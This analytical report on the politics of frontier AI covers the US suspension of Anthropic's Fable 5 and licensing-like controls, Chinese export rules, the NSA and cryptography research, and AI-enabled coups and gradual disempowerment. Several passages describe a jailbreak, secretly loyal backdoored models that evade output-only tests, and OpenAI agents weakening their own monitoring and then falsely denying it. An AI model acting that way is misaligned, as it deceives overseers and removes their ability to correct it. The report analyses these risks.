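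Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026) explained the suit in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, writing that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release their products and which customers could have them, with no oversight from Congress. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still withheld the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government replied on 30 October that all 60 pages it had found were exempt and that disclosing them could cause "grave damage to national security".

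The White House withheld all 30 records on its voluntary AI framework but had to list them, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list. One record is the seven-page framework, and 28 are messages telling AI laboratories which trusted partners the government had cleared to use a model before its release. The earliest message is dated 25 June, so officials were clearing users at least five weeks before they finished the framework. The government says it derived the names from confidential customer lists submitted to the White House's cyber office, which suggests that companies propose their customers and officials approve them.

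The government pointed to a draft of the executive order from 24 May for the framework's legal basis, but it is withholding that draft too.

### The eighteen-day ban on Fable 5

Anthropic released two models on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Fable 5 was for the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer limits on its hacking abilities, was for a small group. Amazon and five other companies then found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards, that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced Mythos, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

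According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department sent the company a letter on 12 June ordering it to cut off every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

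Anthropic and the administration disagree about what led to this. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had been reckless, dismissed the government's concerns and lost its trust. Several people told the outlet that officials had warned Anthropic in advance that this release would be the first test case for the executive order. A source close to the company said that officials gave no details in their first call and asked it to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

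Anthropic said the only evidence it had received was verbal. As the company understood it, the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

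Outsiders can't judge the technical dispute without seeing the jailbreak. But the official's complaint was largely about how Anthropic had behaved on the phone, and a company can't prepare to be judged on that by reading a rule. The Pentagon was also in a separate dispute with Anthropic at the time, so neither side had much goodwill toward the other.

### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

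In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the American use of export controls. It advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality.

The Commerce Department relied on an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the two provisions the letter cited. One concerns military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, although the letter applied to people from every country. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

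A more basic doubt is whether using a model counts as receiving an export. The rules on sharing controlled technology with foreigners inside the United States apply only to its "release". Handing over a model's weights would probably count as a release, but someone who uses Fable sends a question over the internet and gets an answer back without seeing the weights or the code. In 2016 the department said that potential access to a technology isn't a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

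The department could answer that foreign laboratories can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train their own models on the replies, which is called distillation. Anthropic has often complained about Chinese companies doing this. The essay's counterargument is a comparison with ordinary software. Engineers can reconstruct source code from a compiled program, though slowly and imperfectly, yet the rules on release exclude compiled programs. It is therefore hard to see why the possibility of distillation should bring a chatbot's answers under those rules.

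Legion Legaltech, a company that challenged the directive in federal court in Washington on 23 June, also argued that a model's answers are "informational materials", which other American laws protect from trade restrictions.

On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a small set of approved organisations. On 30 June, it dropped the export licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Fable 5 came back the next day. The ban had lasted eighteen days, and Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

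### Licensing by another name

While Fable was still offline, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models, which it had planned to open to everyone on 26 June. It offered them to a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said it was doing so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced this as "bad news". OpenAI also said that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default, according to Stratfor, a geopolitical forecasting firm. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, as quoted by the Center for American Progress.

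Critics who agree on little else concluded that the United States now had a licensing system. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) used similar words in October, when the framework was still unpublished. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two sources aren't independent.

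Their case can be judged against what a licensing authority does. It sets a standard, decides who meets it, and punishes anyone who sells without permission. The NSA's classified threshold serves as the standard. Officials have cleared named customers and, for OpenAI, a whole launch. The order contains no punishment, but the Commerce Department showed on 12 June that it could remove a model from the market with a single letter. OpenAI accepted a limited release two weeks later. It may have done so willingly, but ignoring what had just happened to its main competitor would have been reckless.

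The White House said in a social media post that it was not conducting AI model oversight (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*). It can point to the disclaimer in the order and to the narrow purpose of the official test, which covers only cyber capabilities. Officials told Fox Business that Anthropic could have avoided the controls by engaging more deeply with their concerns. On that account, the June ban was a response to one company's conduct and didn't set a rule for the industry.

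Companies that cooperate have so far faced short delays, such as twelve days for GPT-5.6, whereas food and drug regulators often take months or years. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since released more capable models. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order rejects a drug-style regulator for AI but lays the groundwork for one, above all by creating a government test for when a model has become dangerous.

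But for now the American government has much of the power of an ordinary licensing authority and few of the duties. A company that applies for a licence to run a power station can usually read the criteria, expect an answer by some deadline and go to court if it is refused. An AI developer outside the American process can't even read the seven pages. Bills in Congress would put some of the government's powers into law.

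The leading companies may mind this less than expected. Just Security suggests that a vague, voluntary system suits firms with good access to the White House, because they can help write the rules and become trusted partners while smaller competitors lack that access. It describes the administration's method as Farrell and Newman's chokepoint effect applied domestically. Altman endorsed the order on the day it appeared, but his "bad news" three weeks later suggests that he liked it less when it applied to his own product.

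### Why the ban on Fable ended

*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the ban was bound to fail. The government had left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the market, which Anthropic said could find the same flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested GPT-5.5 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. The model completed the attack in one of ten attempts. An earlier version of Mythos had done so more often, but the two were similar in ability. As long as anyone could use GPT-5.5, banning Fable mainly sent customers to OpenAI.

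The ban also hurt defenders. Software companies repair flaws with the same skills criminals use to find them, and a project run by Anthropic had already used Mythos to find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities so that people could fix them. Cody compares the ban to American controls on encryption in the 1990s and a later attempt to control hacking tools. In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to restrict "intrusion software", but the vague wording also covered the tools security firms use to test their clients' defences. After protests, the Commerce Department withdrew its proposed rule.

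Cody's last argument is the familiar one that a model, unlike a chip, is easy to copy and send abroad. That is true of a model whose weights have leaked or that anyone can download, but not of Fable, whose weights stayed on Anthropic's own computers. The company disabled Fable for every customer worldwide on the evening the letter arrived, whereas no one in the 1990s could have disabled PGP for all its users.

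The ban was easy to enforce but had little effect on who could find software flaws, which fits Fishman's point about the need for a near-monopoly. Stratfor warned that further limits would push foreign buyers towards Chinese models.

Although the ban ended, it worked very well as a way to make a company negotiate. Officials wanted Anthropic to change its safeguards and cooperate more closely, and they got both in under three weeks. The letter was probably unsustainable as a permanent restriction.

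### What China restricts

The Chinese government regulated AI products well before 2026. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023, require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. Since January 2021, foreign investors have needed a security review before taking control of a Chinese company in important information technology. Beijing has also tried to keep experts from taking know-how abroad by telling AI leaders to avoid the United States. Companies it oversees impose their own limits too. Press reports in March 2025 said that DeepSeek was restricting some employees' travel and that its parent company was holding their passports.

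By the summer of 2026, Chinese officials were considering going further. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that they had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Such restrictions would have resembled what Washington had just done to Fable.

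On 16 October, China's commerce ministry published a proposal to add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would apply to any company that wanted to install a model containing restricted technology on computers abroad. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, which let one piece of software call on another. Technology that companies had already made public, in open-source releases or academic papers, would also be exempt.

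China's draft export-control revision is strictest about technology close to the state. It would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, key infrastructure or core government work, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. The full revision covers 40 technologies and would ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of 26. Twelve of the 40 concern solar power and five concern biomedicine.

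China describes its proposed export controls as a routine revision aimed at no particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. The commerce ministry also said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes and rewrites malicious software by itself. Preventing such misuse can't explain the controls on solar technology. Protecting a commercial lead fits the whole list better, since China leads the world in making solar panels.

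The exemption for online services makes sense for a government that wants influence as well as secrecy. A foreign company that builds its products on a Chinese model over the internet pays a Chinese supplier and comes to depend on it, but never gets a copy of the model. Washington's letter of 12 June, by contrast, cut off foreigners who were using an American model online, even though this kind of access gives away the least technology and creates the most dependence.

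Open releases are harder for Beijing to regulate because Chinese companies win foreign users by giving models away. The ministry promised simplified licensing for exports of open-source technology and for Chinese companies that run their own computing centres overseas. Even a simplified licence would let officials examine a new model before it became public and therefore exempt. Companies have had to register certain transfers abroad since 16 October. Public consultation on the rest of the rules closed on 15 November, and the final version is to follow.

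### Who controls a discovery?

So far governments had mostly intervened when a product was ready. A dispute over cryptography in late 2026 was about the research itself.

AI models had become good enough to find weaknesses in the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers, with results produced by an internal Claude model. One described a new attack, and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break the new American standards, though it expected the attack to improve. The US standards agency said on 3 December that it remained confident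 in the standards.

The laboratories had also found weaknesses they did not publish. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that these weaknesses concern cryptography now in use and had led American officials to urge a faster switch to newer methods, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

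*The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). The companies replied on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

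This is the clearest case so far of an American agency trying to direct AI research. It is far weaker than the legal control over nuclear physics in 1946, because the NSA could only make requests. The NSA had a similar voluntary arrangement in the early 1980s, when it invited academics to send it their cryptography papers before publication.

The agency's motives are hard to read because it both protects American systems and reads other countries' messages. The first job is a reason to keep a weakness quiet until engineers have repaired it, and the second is a reason to keep it quiet for longer. In December 2026, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*). She pointed out that no one can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.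 If she is right, a pause in California would protect messages only until somebody elsewhere ran a similar search.

### Access and direction

The table gives scores for frontier AI on the tests of access and direction as of early December 2026. The scores are judgements and exclude chips.

| Test | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Partly. Officials clear early users, have delayed one launch and have withdrawn one model, but the public can buy most frontier models. | Partly. The state reviews public services at home and has proposed controls on transfers abroad, but leaves foreign online use open. |
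| Direction | Mostly no. Companies decide what to train and study. The government can interrupt a release and has asked for one pause in research. | Partly. Companies choose most of their research, under rules on content and close official guidance. |

At the start of 2026, the United States would have scored "mostly no" on both tests, so the change in access has been quick. It is also reversible, since a court could find that using a model isn't an export, and another president could drop a framework that rests on no statute. The American score on direction might have been higher if the June letter had lasted, because it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models they were working on, and a laboratory that suddenly loses part of its research staff doesn't fully control its own work.

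Most other governments have no frontier developer to regulate, so they are better placed to spend money than to withhold anything. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would try to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for a few very large computing centres. South Korea's 2026 budget set aside 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) for AI, roughly three times the previous year's figure. India approved about $1.25 billion over five years in 2024, and Britain has promised up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit that backs domestic companies. Four American companies, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, together spent more than $350 billion on capital investment in 2025, much of it on data centres. The government programmes make AI more political on the funding test, but all except the European one are small compared with what these four companies spend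 in a few weeks or months.

### Agreements between rivals

The United States and China have made several agreements on AI, some much firmer than others. Governments would have little reason to accept such limits if they thought about AI only in terms of relative power.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments said so in their published accounts of the meeting. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. If an AI agent from one country broke into a power grid in the other, officials could prevent a disaster by using the channel to explain that nobody had ordered an attack.

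After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). No written statement released after the talks contained this commitment. Officials can easily deny or reinterpret a spoken promise, and a general drawing up plans for drones has no written rule to follow.

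None of these agreements limits what either country may develop or whom it may refuse to supply. China published its export proposal only a month after the dialogue began. Similarly, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, to reduce the risk of accidental war, but both kept building missiles.

The most formal step came on 21 November 2026, when governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. These weapons can select and attack targets without a human decision, and governments had been discussing them for 13 years. Experts now have two years to write a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, November 2026). The United States had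 proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Even a strong treaty would leave these weapons highly political, since governments would be deciding together what engineers may build. But such a treaty would be evidence against the claim that governments make these decisions only to gain an advantage over one another.

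## How could AI change struggles for power inside a state?

A ruler who controls advanced AI could use it against opponents at home, so people competing for power inside a state have their own reasons to want control of it. Governments, however, have mostly justified their new powers over AI by pointing to foreign rivals and hackers.

### Rulers need people who can refuse

In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu had an army, a secret police force and a party with almost four million members. When the army changed sides on 22 December, he fled by helicopter from the roof of the party's headquarters, and soldiers shot him three days later.

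Every ruler depends on other people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can leak or delay a plan, workers can strike, and taxpayers can hide their money. A ruler therefore has to offer them something in return, such as wages, legal rights or a vote. Carvalho argues that the advanced economies built their welfare states to stave off socialist revolution.

A refusal can matter even if somebody else carries out the order. In 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. A third official then dismissed the prosecutor. The resignations caused an uproar, and Nixon resigned the following year.

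Workers and soldiers can check a ruler's power by refusing to do their jobs. AI could weaken this check by doing those jobs instead. If machines can keep the power stations running and drones can guard the palace, strikes and mutinies are less of a threat, and the ruler has less reason to bargain with workers and soldiers.

The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse to take part. Suppose a plot needs *n* people and fails if any of them refuses. If each has a 95 per cent chance of going along with it and they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 77 per cent for five people, 60 per cent for ten and less than 1 per cent for a hundred. Real soldiers don't decide independently, since they tend to join whichever side they expect to win. But a plotter who can replace ninety-five of the hundred with machines still removes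 most of the danger that someone will refuse.

Both challengers and whoever is in office have reason to seek control of AI. If an opposition party expects the president to get obedient machines first, it has reason to block them, demand a share of control, or get its own. The president may then see these precautions as a threat. In this way, a security dilemma like the one between states could arise within a state.

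### Three routes to a coup

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) give the most detailed account of how someone might use AI to seize a state. They consider AI that is better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They stressed that such AI was far beyond what existed in April 2025. AI has become much better at hacking since then, but no army yet has robots that can replace its infantry.

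AI could help a leader seize power if it is made openly loyal to that leader. In one scenario, an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority when the two conflict. The head of state then has soldiers who might obey an illegal order, even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them. Because leaders have legitimate authority, training a system to obey the head of state may seem reasonable at the time.

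Even without robots, loyal AI in government offices could help a leader gain power. Most governments have legal powers that they seldom use because they lack staff. A tax office that can examine only a few percent of returns could use cheap AI to examine every return filed by the opposition's donors. Davidson and colleagues count such selective enforcement as a route to backsliding, in which an elected leader removes the checks on his power from inside the system. Backsliding may require less advanced technology than a robot army would, and it has happened in fairly mature democracies, including Venezuela and Hungary.

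Another route is secret loyalty. A company's chief executive could instruct the AI that does the company's research to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would help design their successors, and eventually the company might sell a secretly loyal system to the army. This would be hard to hide today because training a model takes many engineers and any of them might notice, but it would be much easier if AI had replaced them.

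Some evidence supports parts of this route. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that people can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models, and that tests that examine only a model's answers can miss them. These models are still far from being able to pursue one person's interests for years inside an army.

The remaining route is exclusive access to the best models. A few people who had it could gain a decisive advantage even if no army or ministry used AI. They might use the models to design weapons, find loopholes in the constitution or hack into other people's robots. Davidson and colleagues expect the number of leading developers to shrink as costs rise and possibly as a government merges them. They also expect executives and senior officials to keep the most dangerous capabilities for themselves on security grounds.

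AI's effect on struggles for power inside a state depends heavily on how fast AI improves itself. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of a 40 per cent chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI takes over AI research. If that happened, a company four months ahead of its rivals would have an enormous lead. If progress doesn't speed up this much and several companies are competing at the frontier, no small group will have the best AI to itself for long.

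Restrictions on who can use the newest models have grown. Tom Davidson told Gultasli, in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, that holding back models with dangerous abilities, as Anthropic did with Mythos, could give only a few hundred or a few thousand people access to a very powerful technology. The American government's trusted-partner system has a similar effect while it delays a model's general release.

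The routes can reinforce one another. In a scenario set in 2030, Davidson and colleagues imagine a scientist who runs a single American AI project. He replaces his researchers with AI that obeys only him, and has it make every later system secretly loyal to him. No outside body has AI good enough to detect this. The army buys the systems, and its robots later surround the White House on his orders. Congress, the Pentagon and the auditors would all have to fail for this to happen, so the scenario is better read as a list of things to guard against than as a forecast.

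### Can rules prevent an AI-assisted coup?

Davidson and colleagues propose rules for how people may use AI, technical measures to enforce them, and ways to give more people the power to object. The table matches their main proposals to the three routes.

| Route | Who could use it most easily | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | Heads of state, generals and company executives | Train AI to follow the law; require several officials to approve important military orders |
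| Secret loyalty | Company executives, and perhaps officials or foreign spies | Audit models, training data and code; buy military AI from several independent developers |
| Exclusive access | Company executives and senior officials | Disclose what unreleased models can do; share capabilities with legislators, auditors and the public where this is safe; avoid a single national project |

The calculation about plotters helps to explain the case for using several AI suppliers. A hundred people may disagree about an illegal order, but a hundred copies of one model will probably all respond in the same way. If the model has a 95 per cent chance of obeying, the chance that every copy obeys is also close to 95 per cent. If the plotter needs systems from five independent developers, each with the same chance of obeying, the chance that all five obey falls to about 77 per cent. It falls further if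 some developers have trained their models much more carefully to refuse.

A rule that AI must follow the law is hard to apply in a constitutional crisis, when a president and a court may each claim that the law is on their side. A robot outside parliament may not have enough information to judge, and a plotter could feed it false news. Davidson and colleagues admit that they don't know which rules would work best, and that very cautious rules would make AI less useful and so easier to abandon.

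A determined leader could remove many of the safeguards. Their proponents answer that some would be hard for one person to remove, such as the terms on which a company sells AI to the government. The Pentagon's demands on Anthropic show how hard a military may push against such terms. Proponents also argue that many people who might seize power would do so only if an easy opportunity arose, so a president who never has sole command of a robot army may never seriously consider using one. This seems plausible for opportunists, but removing the temptation offers little protection against someone who takes office already planning to rule for life.

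Rivalry between states makes these safeguards harder to adopt. A government that fears foreign spies will want fewer people to know what its best models can do, but protecting against a coup requires more people to know. A merged national project might keep secrets better, but it would also give whoever ran it the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. Rivalry between states can therefore raise the risk of a coup even if nobody in the government wants one when the project begins.

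### Losing power without a coup

People could also lose their hold over the state without anybody seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments stay attentive to citizens partly because of elections and partly because they need citizens' taxes, their service in the army and police, and their work in the courts and ministries. Each time AI takes over some of this work, governments need citizens a little less.

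AI could make a government less dependent on taxing its citizens. More than four-fifths of American federal revenue comes from taxes on individuals' incomes and payrolls, so mass unemployment would be a disaster for the Treasury as well as for the unemployed. If most revenue came from a few AI companies, the government could lose those workers' taxes and still pay its bills. Countries with a lot of oil often have a similar problem, which economists call the resource curse, where rulers can neglect schools because their revenue comes from oil.

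Unlike a coup, gradual disempowerment might have no winner. A minister may let AI draft regulations because it is quicker, and a company may let it choose suppliers because competitors do. After many such decisions, people may no longer understand the system well enough to change it, even if they can still vote. Changes in different areas can also reinforce one another. For example, companies that earn more from AI can spend some of the money on influencing politics and culture.

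Carvalho gives a more economic account, with clearer winners. He expects governments under pressure from foreign rivals to exempt AI companies from many ordinary rules, then finance them and protect them from spies and competition. With cheaper capital and lighter regulation, the companies could buy up firms in energy, logistics and other industries. They could also wait to raise prices until their customers had dismissed most of their staff. By the four tests, AI would then be close to fully political, although it might be hard to tell whether the state controlled the companies or the reverse.

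AI companies' bargaining power would grow as the government's other sources of revenue shrank. A government that had lost much of its income tax revenue, and had more unemployed people to support, would have to raise the money from AI companies and negotiate with them over how to spend it. The companies could also punish opponents by refusing them access to AI or quietly giving them a worse version. Eventually, in Carvalho's account, the wealthy would no longer depend on workers and could dismantle public education and other twentieth-century reforms.

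Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. The giant companies can grow only if the best AI stays expensive and hard to copy. He acknowledges that DeepSeek's release of an open-source model in January 2025 made cheap AI more likely. Cheap AI would weaken the companies, but it wouldn't protect workers, because an employer can dismiss people just as easily when the replacement is free.

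In both accounts, people put up surprisingly little resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes this his main criticism of *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios. He argues that they include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that could slow or reverse the process, such as strikes, protests and changes in public opinion. The expectation of superhuman AI could also cause a social upheaval before anyone builds it, just as a bank can collapse because its customers believe it will. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

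He is right that a smooth slide is unlikely, but people can fight back and lose. When English textile workers known as Luddites began smashing machines in 1811, the government sent thousands of soldiers against them, and the machines stayed in use. Workers have the most leverage while their employers still need them, but that is also when the danger seems most remote. Carvalho cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 62 per cent of people expected AI to have a major impact on the workforce within twenty years, but only 28 per cent expected it to affect their own jobs.

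### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Most of this argument is about AI that doesn't exist yet. The best evidence about rulers and AI comes from an older kind, facial recognition software used with street cameras. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether Chinese police buy more of this software after unrest, whether it prevents further unrest, and how the purchases affect the companies that make it.

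The study used 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. These included protests, political demands and threats such as boycotts. It also used 28,023 contracts that police and other security agencies had signed with facial-recognition companies, out of almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. One police department in Heilongjiang province, for example, ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

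The researchers then compared each prefecture, an administrative area that usually consists of a city and its surroundings, with itself over time:

AIᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = *β* Unrestᵢ,ₜ + *α*ₜ + *γ*ᵢ + *δ*ₜ*X*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ,ₜ

Here *i* is the prefecture and *t* the quarter. The term *γ* removes lasting differences between prefectures, *α* removes changes that affected the whole country, *X* adjusts for things such as population and wealth, and *ε* is whatever remains unexplained. The key number, *β*, measures how security agencies' purchases in one quarter follow unrest in the quarter before. It was about 0.20, which means that when unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure usually varies), purchases rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

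This doesn't prove that unrest caused the purchases, because a booming city might have both more disputes and more money for police equipment. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at unrest that the weather had influenced. A thunderstorm can affect whether people gather, but it gives the police no other obvious reason to buy facial recognition. An algorithm chose the combinations of weather conditions that best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. Thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere was among the best predictors.

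Using only the unrest that these conditions predicted, they found a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38. That figure depends partly on how the method randomly divides the data. When they repeated the calculation with a hundred different divisions, the middle estimate was 0.24, which is probably more reliable and still larger than the original 0.20.

It is harder to tell whether the technology worked. Police bought it where they expected trouble, so a simple comparison might make it look as if facial recognition caused unrest. The researchers asked instead whether weather that usually leads to unrest had less effect in places where security agencies already had more AI. In their main estimate, the effect of such weather on unrest was

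0.92 − 0.23*A*

where *A* is the number of standard deviations by which a prefecture's past purchases exceeded the average. With average purchases, the effect was 0.92. With purchases one standard deviation higher it was 0.69, a reduction of a quarter. The reduction was more than half where the police had also bought many high-resolution cameras.

Several checks support this explanation. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies did not have the same effect, and neither did cameras without AI. But the result is not very strong statistically. In two of the four versions of the main calculation, chance alone would produce an effect this large between 5 and 10 per cent of the time. The police also chose where to buy AI, so unmeasured differences between places could explain part of the result.

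The most direct evidence on whether AI makes rulers less dependent on people comes from police hiring. A year after police departments bought facial recognition, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. AI seems to have replaced some of the people who watch the streets, though the police still needed officers to make arrests.

The purchases also helped the companies. Beraja and colleagues studied firms that won their first security contract in a place with above-average recent unrest. Over the next two years, these firms produced about ten more software products than otherwise expected, an increase of nearly half. About five of the ten were for commercial customers, such as shops. The firms were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms that won contracts from other public bodies in similar places.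 One likely reason is that police contracts gave them access to large amounts of data for training their software.

Together, these results suggest a cycle in which the government buys AI to control people, the purchases improve the AI, and the better AI gives the government more control. This casts doubt on the hope that repression always holds back innovation. But Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main reason for China's success in AI. They studied only facial-recognition firms, so they couldn't tell whether the contracts drew money and talent away from other kinds of AI.

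The contracts date from before ChatGPT, and facial recognition has one narrow use. A modern model could also read messages, write reports and select people to investigate, which might make surveillance much more effective. The study can't show how much more effective, and it doesn't examine whether an army would follow illegal orders.

### Would a ruler escape the old limits?

Rulers have long commanded other people's minds, which *Road Not Taken* calls "Slave Intelligence", and still made terrible mistakes. In 1941 Stalin's spies repeatedly warned him that Germany was about to invade, but he didn't believe them. Better intelligence is of little use to a leader who rejects what he doesn't want to hear, and AI trained to please him may leave it out. Even perfectly loyal AI wouldn't remove foreign enemies, shortages or old age. These limits make permanent rule less likely, but they wouldn't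 necessarily stop someone from taking power or doing great harm with it.

AI may also help the people who keep rulers in check. An opposition party with three lawyers could examine a thousand-page bill overnight, and a court could search millions of government emails for evidence of an illegal order. Davidson told Gultasli that AI could help democracies gather information and negotiate fast enough to keep up with events. Davidson and colleagues think a small group would struggle to take over a country if everyone had access to equally powerful AI, because others could use theirs to expose and resist the plot.

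Equal access to AI wouldn't mean equal power. A citizen and a police force may use the same model, but only the police have surveillance cameras, tax records and jail cells. Open-weight models help a government's opponents because no government can switch the models off, but they don't protect those opponents from drones. The forum post *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* suggests that governments may find mass protests easier to ignore, while lone hackers and saboteurs can still disrupt large systems. If so, some power to resist would pass from crowds to small groups with technical skills, which would be a poor substitute for democracy because these groups don't need majority support.

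A ruler gains from replacing people with AI only if the AI obeys. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied having done so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. A general who saw an AI do this in office work would have good reason not to let it control weapons.

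An AI that disobeys because it misunderstands its orders may fire on the wrong crowd, so its disobedience doesn't protect citizens as a soldier's refusal to fire can. Davidson and colleagues also warn that someone might attempt a coup with AI that only appears loyal, and that the coup might succeed until the AI takes power for itself. Obviously unreliable AI is more likely to deter a coup, but developers are working hard to make AI reliable because ordinary customers want it to do what they ask.

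Until they succeed, a ruler with an automated army would still depend on the engineers who could tell whether it was loyal. He would need far fewer engineers than soldiers, but any one of them might have secretly made the army loyal to someone else.

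## How have the US government, AI companies and voters fought over AI?

Americans fought over AI in the courts, in Congress and at the ballot box in 2026. Most of this was ordinary democratic politics. People sued, lobbied, voted and negotiated contracts under rules that bound both sides, and the losers could try again. A tax on chatbots, for example, is ordinary politics even if it makes one party furious. A fight over a technology becomes a contest for power in a stronger sense when somebody uses control of it to weaken the people who could check or replace them, as a governing party would if it used a chatbot to search the tax records of the opposition's donors.

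The best-documented dispute, between Anthropic and the Pentagon, began as an argument over a contract, but it was also about who gets to decide what the government's AI won't do.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

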